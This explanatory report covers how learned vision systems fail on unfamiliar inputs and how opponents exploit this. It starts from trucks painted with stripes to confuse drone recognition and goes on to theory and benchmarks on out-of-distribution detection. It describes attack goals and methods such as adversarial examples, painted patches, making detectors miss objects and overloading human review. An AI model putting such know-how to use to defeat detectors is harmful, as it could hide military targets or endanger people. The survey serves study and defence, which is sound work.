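# Deliberate exploitation of machine-vision failures on unfamiliar inputs

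## How learned vision systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what an opponent can gain

In June 2026, pictures emerged of Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine painted over with bright stripes. Specialists interviewed in RFE/RL's news report *Zebra Trucks* thought the stripes were an attempt to confuse the image-recognition software of Ukrainian drones.

Developers train a learned vision system on a large number of labelled images instead of writing down what a truck, for example, looks like. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the developers' labels. Such systems read road signs, check faces and screen web pages, and they work well on images like the ones they learned from. On other images they can fail, sometimes with high confidence, and anyone who would benefit from a failure can deliberately supply such images. Researchers have shown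 this many times in the laboratory, but the main dispute in the subject is how far it holds in the field.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. The image enters as a grid of numbers, which pass through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. The last layer produces one score for each label. Training finds weights that give the correct label the highest score on the labelled examples.

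The raw scores can be any numbers at all. To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function. If zᵢ is the score for label i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where k is the number of labels and exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Take three labels, truck, bus and tank, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them is the system's confidence. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.7, the system abstains: it gives no answer, and the image usually goes to a person, or the machine comes to a safe stop. Had the score for truck been 2.2, the confidence would have been 0.71 and the system would have answered.

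The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities always add up to one, and the list has no place for "none of these", so this classifier will divide all its confidence among truck, bus and tank even when the image shows a cow. High confidence means that one label scored well above the others. The image may still not resemble anything in training, and the answer may be right less often than the number suggests. Doubling all three scores, to 4, 2 and 0, keeps their order but raises the confidence in the top label to 0.87.

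An object detector has to locate objects as well as label them. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output for each object as a box (four numbers for position and size) and a label. Many detectors add a confidence for each label and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A typical detector considers many candidate boxes, discards those that score below a threshold and merges duplicates. A classifier's low-confidence result can be flagged to a person, but if every box over a truck scores below the detector's threshold, the truck is simply missing from the output.

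### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

The training distribution is the range of images, with their relative frequencies, from which developers drew a system's training examples. If nine in ten truck pictures show a green truck in daylight, greenness and daylight are part of the distribution too, and training does little to teach the system to separate them from being a truck. Most developers assume that the images a system meets in use will come from the same distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. A difference between the training distribution and the distribution of images met in use is a distribution shift, and an input unlike the training distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

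An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object (semantic shift) or because a known object looks different (covariate shift), and the two can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has no such category, and covariate shift with a system that performs worse at night even though the categories are familiar. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), while the relation of labels to images, P(Y|X), stays the same, so a truck at night is still labeled a truck. Semantic shift has a less settled definition, and some writers include cases where an old label has changed its meaning.

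How a system should respond depends on which kind of unfamiliar input it receives. A good system would correctly label a known object that looks unusual, because the right label is on its list. For a new kind of object the list has no right label, and Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction. The striped truck belongs to the first kind. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that the stripes are effective because such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. This does not mean that a system should generalise as broadly as possible. Geert De Cubber, a roboticist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that nobody wants a detector trained on military buses to generalise to school buses.

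Vision systems can also fail on familiar inputs, and they label many unfamiliar ones correctly. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a traffic-sign detector built for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions its makers planned for. A rare European sign lies within them but may appear in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that has plenty of training images, because of how the developers set up the training. A rule that only compared new images with the training images would have no basis for flagging this last sign.

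### Accident, disguise and calculation

Most distribution shift is accidental. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a camera that produces blurred images, weather worse than the designers allowed for, training data that over-represent some situations because others were too dangerous or expensive to record, and a change of setting, such as importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. Fog is no more likely to occur where it would do the most harm, so a test on a fair sample of foggy images gives a usable estimate of how often the system will fail in fog. An average failure rate is much less useful against an opponent, because an opponent who has found one failure in a thousand and can reproduce it will use it every time.

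Deliberate shift need not involve any calculation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to ignore a stop sign can knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in every light. Fraudsters seem to reason in the same way. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examined 451,000 real phishing websites, which imitate trusted companies to steal passwords, and found that some attackers targeted the detection models directly, while others imitated harmless logos or used even simpler tricks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, say that the attackers they know of mostly use simple tactics.

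In the remaining case, the attacker calculates how to make the model fail. An adversarial example, in the usual narrow sense, is an input altered in this way. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) worked with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They used the network's parameters to compute which pixels most affected its output. By altering those pixels, they made the network misread a digit as another digit of their choice in 97.1 percent of attempts. They changed 4.02 percent of the pixels on average, or about 32 in each 28-by-28 image, and people still read the original digit. The result proves that such failures exist, but it involved tiny grey images and an attacker who could change the pixels directly, so it provides very little evidence about the recognition of physical objects such as trucks. An adversarial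 patch applies the same idea to physical objects, using a printed or painted pattern computed to disturb a vision model.

Some researchers draw these lines elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, including the fallen stop sign, and Yang and colleagues classify computed examples as covariate shift. Disguise and calculation are still worth separating because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it produces inputs of a fixed kind, and the defender can collect some and train on them. If the method starts from the current model, the attacker can run it again on the retrained model, so no fixed collection of examples will be enough. Paint is a method of the first kind, but retraining may take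 thousands of new images, and the attacker can repaint in the meantime.

### Four things an opponent may want

Papernot and colleagues list four goals for an attacker targeting a classifier, in increasing order of ambition: lowering the model's confidence; changing the label to any other; producing an input, perhaps meaningless to a person, that gets a chosen label; and making a particular input get a chosen label. An attacker targeting a detector has two more possible goals, which Nguyen and colleagues call object vanishing and object fabrication. For the system's operator, these attacks can have four outcomes: a miss, a false alarm, a wrong label, or so much uncertainty that the system abstains.

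A miss is a failure to report an object that is there, as when a car does not brake for a pedestrian or a drone flies past a truck. A person who reviews every report the system makes will catch some of its other errors but not its misses, because a miss produces no report. Someone must also watch the raw images to catch those.

A false alarm, in which the system reports an object that is not there, can lead to a needless emergency stop, a wasted munition or, at worst, an attack on something that was never a target. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that fabricate so many boxes that the detector falls behind, which is serious for any system that has to work in real time. People may also respond more slowly to an alarm after many false ones.

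In a wrong-label error, the system finds the object but misidentifies it, for example by labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign or an army truck as a civilian one. The harm depends on which labels it confuses. Confusing two models of truck may do no harm, but mistaking a military vehicle for a civilian one means missing a target, and the reverse mistake may get people killed. This is why the 2015 list's distinction between causing any wrong label and causing a particular one matters.

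Lowering a system's confidence achieves nothing if the system has no confidence threshold, because the top label stays the same. If the system withholds answers below a threshold, an opponent can lower confidence to suppress correct answers. In the example above, reducing the truck's score from 2.2 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.71 to 0.67. The system still correctly ranks "truck" first but no longer reports it. Opponents can also exploit OOD detectors, which score each input for unfamiliarity and flag those past a threshold, because a flag, as Hodge and colleagues note, may trigger human intervention or a fallback mode.

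The operator loses time when an opponent makes a system refer more images to human reviewers. Suppose a system examines 10,000 images a day and refers 1 percent of them to a reviewer, who needs a minute for each, or 100 minutes in total. If an opponent can raise the share to 10 percent, the reviewing takes nearly 17 hours, and the operator must hire people, lower the confidence threshold, or leave some images unreviewed. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates violations of integrity, which make a system's output wrong, from breakdowns of availability, which keep users from getting timely service. Papernot and colleagues classed confidence reduction as a threat to integrity, but it probably belongs under availability when the system abstains on low-confidence images.

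### What an opponent knows and can touch

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its structure, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, though many studies let the attacker submit images and see the labels or even the confidence scores. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Papernot and colleagues divided this range into five levels, from an attacker who has the network and its training data to one who has only collected some inputs and their outputs. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies studying them as a way to test systems against the worst case. The worst case includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence and targets it directly.

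An army in the field usually has less information about its target than a black-box attacker in a laboratory, because it cannot query an enemy drone. It can observe which of its own vehicles survive, but each survival has several possible explanations.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A digital attack changes the pixels that enter the model, while a physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera. A physical attack must still work when distance, angle and light vary, and within the limits of printers and paint. Detectors are harder to attack this way than classifiers because, as NIST explains, the attacker has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes.

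A defence that stops a white-box digital attacker may not stop a black-box painter, who knows far less about the model but can make much larger changes, such as painted stripes. Laboratory studies commonly limit the attacker to very small changes so that a person won't notice them. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attack would have to be undetectable and found no compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as crudely as viewers will tolerate, and a disguised truck can look absurd as long as it can still drive.

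### What each kind of study can answer

Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern. The phishing study found that some detection models with high accuracy on curated data performed notably badly on real websites. Interpreting a result therefore requires considering where it came from.

Mathematical results can establish that a guarantee is possible or impossible for a whole class of models, under assumptions that a real system may not meet. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with known labels, measure how often systems err and how often OOD detectors notice unfamiliar images when no one is attacking. Digital experiments add an attacker with stated knowledge and test whether a damaging input exists and can be found. Experiments on defences measure how much of the damage remains once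 the defender has responded. Their results depend on the strength of the attacks used, and NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones.

Outdoor trials test whether an effect survives weather, distance and a moving camera. Nguyen and colleagues call real-world evaluation exceptionally costly, which helps explain why there is so much less of it. Observing systems in use shows what opponents do, but seldom why a system failed. When a drone passes over a painted truck, for example, outsiders can seldom tell whether the paint had anything to do with it. Wargames and strategic studies examine what commanders and governments do once such failures occur, or once they suspect them. These studies can show how inadvertent escalation might happen, where a state's actions widen a conflict in a way it did not foresee, but they are weak evidence of how likely it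 is.

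## What mathematical results say about confidence and detection

Softmax makes a classifier divide its confidence among its labels, but the split can be even. A network with three labels could give each a third when shown an unfamiliar image, and a confidence threshold would then catch the image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, instead concentrate their confidence on one label once the input is extreme enough.

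### Confidence far from the training data

The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each label's score is a linear function of the input. The formula changes when a unit switches, so the space of possible inputs splits into flat-sided regions, and one linear formula gives the scores within each region. The number of regions is finite because the network has finitely many units.

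Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a straight ray, which crosses from region to region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters a last one and stays there. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the gap between the top score and the next grows without limit, and because softmax depends only on the gaps, the top probability approaches 1.

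If a model gives two labels scores of 2x and x for an input x, the scores differ by x, so the top label's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If every training example lay between 0 and 1, the model would be far more confident about 10 than about any of them.

A popular remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 10, the probability at x = 10 drops to 0.73, but at x = 100 it is 0.99995 again. Hein and colleagues point out that neither this remedy nor an option to reject uncertain inputs can detect these cases.

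The theorem has three conditions. First, no two labels may have scores that change in exactly the same way throughout a region, which would be very unusual in a normally trained network. Second, the direction must not be one in which two labels tie for the fastest-growing score, but almost every direction meets this condition. Third, the input must be able to grow without limit. A camera records each pixel between zero and a fixed maximum, so multiplying a photograph by ten gives numbers that no camera can produce. The theorem therefore does not directly describe any ordinary photograph, including one of a striped truck, which has an unusual pattern but ordinary pixel values. It also does not imply that the confident answer is wrong, since a network that labels a brightened picture of a truck "truck" with near-certainty is right.

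Hein and colleagues also trained networks on four sets of small images, fed them random noise and scaled the noise up until the confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the pixel values back into the legal range, and at least 98.7 percent of the noise images still received more than 95 percent confidence. Networks can therefore be extremely confident about meaningless images with valid pixel values, though this was measured on particular networks and does not follow from the theorem.

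In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score depends on the input's distance from the training examples, whose influence fades with distance. Far from all of them the scores approach zero, so each of K labels gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit formula for the distance required, and called achieving the same for standard neural networks a very important open problem. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to interventions, restates a later theorem that partly solves it. The theorem keeps the ReLU network but adds an estimate of how densely the training examples fill the space of the network's outputs. Under mild conditions this density falls to zero along almost every ray, so the system can report that it has no evidence. But this theorem, too, describes inputs that grow without limit.

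Training can reduce overconfidence without changing a network's design, but only on the kinds of input it covers. Hein and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. They also trained it to spread its confidence evenly across the ten labels when shown noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten labels, and its accuracy on the photographs did not get worse. On CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects, its average confidence was 0.764 both before and after the noise training.

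Many current networks use smoother units than the ReLU, and the proof does not automatically extend to them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines networks built from one such unit, the GELU, and reports that their output grew as the input moved in either direction. A single GELU levels off in one direction, since it is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. The network's output presumably grew in both because a network contains units facing each way.

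### Why a model of likelihood does not solve the problem

A classifier learns which label goes with an image, without learning whether the image is plausible. The natural response is to train a second model, a generative one, to assess plausibility. It learns a probability density over images, which measures how concentrated the training distribution is around each one, and the system could refuse to label any image whose density, or likelihood, is too low. There was good reason to expect this to work because, as *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains, training by maximum likelihood also brings the model's distribution as close as possible, by a standard measure, to the one that produced the data.

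Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured likelihood by the average number of bits the model would need to encode each of the 3,072 pixel values in an image, with fewer bits meaning higher likelihood. The new photographs needed 3.46 bits per value and the house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model produced the same error, and averaging five separately trained models hardly changed the result. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

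Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, meaning that their pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less. If a bell curve is fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1, data with the same mean and variance v have an average log-density of a constant minus v/2. Data with a smaller variance therefore score higher than the data the curve was fitted to. Fading the photographs towards grey raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts, and images of a single colour scored highest. The calculation is approximate and covers a restricted type of model, but the same behaviour appeared more widely in the experiments.

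A model can give house numbers such a high density and yet never generate one because probability is density multiplied by volume. With 3,072 independent bell curves, the densest point has every value at zero, but a random draw almost always lands about 55 away from it (the square root of 3,072), because there is far more volume at that distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed testing whether a likelihood is typical of the training data, so that a suspiciously high value also counts as a warning. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, and got good detection by correcting for this. *A Geometric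 Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) accounts for the one-way pattern: unfamiliar images get high likelihoods without being generated only when they are simpler than the training images, meaning they can vary in fewer independent ways.

These corrections make likelihood more useful, but any detector that reduces an image to one number can still miss a change in the distribution of images. Suppose many different images receive a score of 5. A new source could produce some of them more often and others less often without changing how often a 5 comes up. Doing this at every score gives a different distribution of images with an identical distribution of scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which extends a proof from 2021, shows that several distinct distributions can share the same distribution of scores in this way. These distributions are mathematical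 constructions and need not resemble anything a camera would capture.

### When detection can be learned

Learning theory can address whether a good detector is possible without examining detectors one by one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that trains only on familiar images, then meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. It has to label the familiar images and flag the unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable, for a given collection of possible situations, if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best that its type of model can achieve as training examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection. The paper proves that detection cannot have this guarantee for all distributions at once. Ordinary classification can, because its test images come from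 the same distribution as its training images.

One obstacle to learning a detector is that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose the same picture of a grey van could come from either. The best rule accepts the picture if unfamiliar vans are rare and flags it if they are common. The training examples contain no information about how common they are, so collecting more does not help. Learning is possible only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest error on familiar images and the lowest error on unfamiliar ones.

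Removing the overlap does not guarantee that detection can be learned either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the original theorem for this case and disproved one of the 2022 paper's conjectures. Any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many situations, including some with unfamiliar images in the spaces between the examples. Accepting images in those spaces risks missing many unfamiliar ones, but rejecting them flags many familiar ones. If a share α of the images is unfamiliar, no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation, which is one image in four when half are unfamiliar.

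Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions. For the fully connected networks that Fang and colleagues analysed, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the network is large enough, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, and a learner relying on finiteness alone might have to see a substantial fraction of them.

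It is more useful to assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. If no unfamiliar image lies within a known distance τ of any familiar one, a learner can accept only images within τ of a training example. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this rule never accepts an unfamiliar image and wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. If the familiar images also lie within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples will suffice. Otherwise the number depends on the situation, and this weaker guarantee does not meet the 2022 definition of learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without a gap if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images changes smoothly enough.

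All of these conditions are assumptions about images that the learner has not seen. A gap between photographs of trucks and medical scans is plausible, and Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable where the images clearly differ in both subject and style. They left open the harder case, where familiar and unfamiliar images resemble each other. Their longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the theory to a second measure of performance and repeats the warning not to expect a detector that works everywhere. An opponent who chooses the unfamiliar images has a strong reason to violate the assumption of a gap by picking images close to the familiar ones.

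Detectors that adjust themselves in use have a different weakness. When the surroundings change, a fixed threshold may produce too many false alarms, so some systems reset it using the unlabelled images that come in, and some of those images may be hostile. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026) proves that no method working without labels can avoid a trade-off between limiting false alarms and catching hostile images. Suppose that the operator wants to flag at most 5 percent of ordinary images, and that a tenth of the incoming images are hostile but score exactly like the strangest 5 percent of the ordinary ones. The old threshold would flag all of the hostile images and 5 percent of the rest, or 14.5 percent of the total. The system would see exactly the same scores if there were no opponent and ordinary images had become stranger, say because the weather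 had changed. To limit false alarms to 5 percent in that case, it must flag only 5 of the 14.5 percent, so during an attack it catches only about 34 percent of the hostile images. Having a person check some of the flagged images would distinguish the two cases.

### Detecting altered images and classifying them

The results so far concern unfamiliar images in general. For adversarial examples, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection and classification are closely linked. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier, since a detector only has to flag a tampered image and need not recover the right label.

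Suppose a detector labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. One can use it to build a classifier that always gives a label and withstands changes up to ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an image the detector accepts and uses that image's label.

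The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many. A similar construction turns a classifier into a detector with twice the range, though that detector may reject more unaltered images.

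The drawback is that the search is computationally intractable for a neural network, so the construction does not provide a usable classifier. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier could match it. Tramèr doubts that this leaves much room for hope, because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. This argument is empirical, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

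The theorem is most useful for checking claims. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into the classifiers they would imply, and 12 of these would have been far better than any then known. Most of the detectors' designers had not tried adaptive attacks. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) had tried one in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, but their results still implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 56 percent accuracy against changes for which the best known classifier had 10 percent. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker within the limit could have replaced one digit with another. Tramèr concludes that their attack was probably too weak. Results backed by certificates, which are proofs that no change within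 a stated limit can alter an output, fit the theorem much better. The best certified detector had 37 percent accuracy against changes twice as large as those for which the best certified classifier had 39 percent.

The proof does not cover adversarial patches. It relies on the rule that two steps of length ε/2 add up to at most ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, breaks this rule, because two small patches in opposite corners give an image that no single small patch could produce from the original. So for painted or printed patterns, it remains open whether detection is much easier than correct classification.

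### Possibility and frequency

A single bad case, however rare, is enough to make an impossibility theorem true. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice, despite the pessimistic theory, because real data are better behaved than the worst case and because tests use average examples. The worst case matters more against an opponent, but proving that a damaging image exists does not establish how hard it is to find or whether anyone could paint it on a vehicle. These theorems also do not determine failure rates, which depend on the images a system actually receives.

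Images can become harder to flag as they look less like the training data, although the theory that a gap makes detection possible seems to suggest the opposite. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images and often found this pattern for hard-to-detect marks. With a network trained to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, many methods flagged red ink on the skin more reliably than black ink, although black looks less like a lesion. This does not refute any theorem, because the methods do not measure distance as a person would, and a mark conspicuous to a person may lie in a direction that a detector is largely insensitive to.

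## Benchmark tests of recognition on unfamiliar images

A model's failure rate on a benchmark depends heavily on how researchers chose the images. Failures on the best-known sets have become much rarer since 2020, at least for large models, but progress on overhead imagery has been much slower.

### The early tests

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but a leading neural network labelled them as familiar objects with near-certainty. They found the images by computer search, so the result does not show how often a camera would record one. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated digital models of familiar objects into unusual poses and found that networks often misidentified them.

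Most later tests build on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. The usual measure is accuracy on 50,000 photographs held back from training. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes ImageNet-C, which degrades these photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at several strengths. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes two sets of new photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural images that standard models failed to classify, covering 200 of ImageNet's kinds of object. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual positions, taken from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. It covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

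ImageNet-A contains only photographs that existing models got wrong, so those models were bound to do badly on it. A later model with just as many weaknesses could do much better on the same photographs if its weaknesses were different.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy dropped substantially on naturally different photographs. Methods that protected models against artificial damage gave little or no consistent benefit on these photographs. Only training on larger datasets helped broadly, but even 1,000 times more data fell far short of eliminating the drop.

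### Where large encoders stand

A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other software can use. Many recent encoders learn from billions of web images with captions. They can then classify "zero-shot", which means comparing an image with the names of the possible labels and choosing the closest, without any training on the benchmark. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracy for a family of encoders in three sizes:

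| Size of vision encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet, 113 labels | ObjectNet, 313 labels | Satellite scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 billion parameters | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.32 billion parameters | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| 1.88 billion parameters | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

The largest model does better on ImageNet-A and the usual version of ObjectNet than on ImageNet, partly because it chooses among 200 labels on ImageNet-A and 113 on ObjectNet instead of 1,000. With all 313 ObjectNet labels, its accuracy drops to 79.0 percent. The longer list makes the task harder, but the paper also points out that the usual version favors models that do particularly well on ImageNet's categories.

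The smallest model is only 7 points behind the largest on ImageNet but 30 points behind on ImageNet-A. It also receives images at half the resolution, so model size may not explain the whole difference. A cheap drone has little computing power, so the first row is probably a better guide to its abilities than the last.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports similar progress for an encoder that learned from images without captions. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet, the encoder scored 86.9 percent on ImageNet-A and 79.0 percent on ObjectNet, up from 81.7 and 66.4 percent for its predecessor, DINOv2. It gained only about one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also had the lowest error on ImageNet-C of the encoders compared.

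Object detection has improved as well. The standard score, mean average precision, measures how accurately a detector draws boxes around objects and labels them. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same categories of object under six kinds of distribution shift. The two sets contain different pictures, so these scores do not prove that the shift did not reduce accuracy. But the paper's measure of robustness implies that older detectors with the same COCO score would have got only about 30 on COCO-O.

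Small differences near the top of such rankings mean little, because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong or incomplete. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of ImageNet's test images. About 38 percent showed objects from more than one category, and 4 percent matched no label. With the new labels, GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model from 2024, scored 82.4 percent instead of 76.4 percent, while the best specialised classifier stayed at about 90 percent. Faulty labels therefore accounted for nearly half of the original gap between the two models.

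Newer chat models still lose accuracy when images change, at least in puzzles. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on mazes, counting and similar tasks, first in a standard form and then with larger grids, new rules or a new appearance. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 86.1 to 74.7 percent, GPT-6 Astra from 82.2 to 71.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 from 62.8 to 40.0. The second set was also harder, so unfamiliarity explains only part of these drops. A small model that Han and colleagues had trained on the standard puzzles fell further, from 75.2 to 43.9 percent. It had scored within 7 points of GPT-6 Astra on those puzzles, so a narrowly trained system can look almost as capable as a general one when it is tested only on familiar images.

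### Whether the test images are still unfamiliar

Large training sets complicate all of these results, because the billions of web images used to train an encoder may include many blurred, snowy and oddly angled pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images, for the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. The distance between ImageNet-C and LAION was about 40 on a standard measure for comparing image collections.

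Li, Klein and colleagues then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On the same measure, the distorted images were at a distance of about 70 from LAION. The test covers 16 broad categories, one of which is cars and trucks, and each distortion has five strengths. A large encoder trained on LAION correctly classified 99.8 percent of the undistorted photographs and between 24.6 and 88.2 percent of the distorted ones, depending on the distortion. The researchers set the highest strengths so that people or a mid-sized model would be reduced to guessing, which limits what the absolute scores mean.

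Further training the same encoder on about 336,000 images with these distortions raised its scores to between 67.4 and 97.8 percent. The distorted images therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, but the encoder had failed to use it. A defender who knows what the unfamiliar images will look like can recover much of the lost accuracy by training on similar ones.

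The study also tested 58 vision models against 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people did better on some of the strongest. The models' training data probably did not include these distortions, so the result is evidence that the progress since 2020 is not due only to training on the test images.

Whether overlap between training and test images matters depends on the use. A system that recognises trucks in fog because its training set contained foggy trucks is just as useful in fog, but its score on foggy trucks is poor evidence of how it would handle a truck whose appearance is new.

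### Objects in odd poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, studied Alcorn's question with human subjects as well as models. They took digital models of 51 kinds of object, rotated each at random 180 times, and had a strong network label the resulting images. The test used upright views, rotated views the network had labeled correctly, and rotated views it had mislabeled. People and other models then chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

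Five vision networks averaged 99.6 percent on upright objects and 67.1 percent on rotated ones. People scored 98.9 percent on the rotated objects with unlimited viewing time, but only 69.8 percent when the image appeared for 40 milliseconds. Among vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5 percent, GPT-4o 84.8 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7. Newer versions have since replaced all three, but by 2024 at least one model, Gemini, had nearly matched people's untimed score on this test.

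The selection made the test harder for networks, since one network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. The five networks scored 80.0 percent on the rotated images that the first network had classified correctly and 54.2 percent on those it had misclassified. People did about equally well on both groups. Different networks therefore tend to fail on the same views, which makes a second network a weaker safeguard than it might seem.

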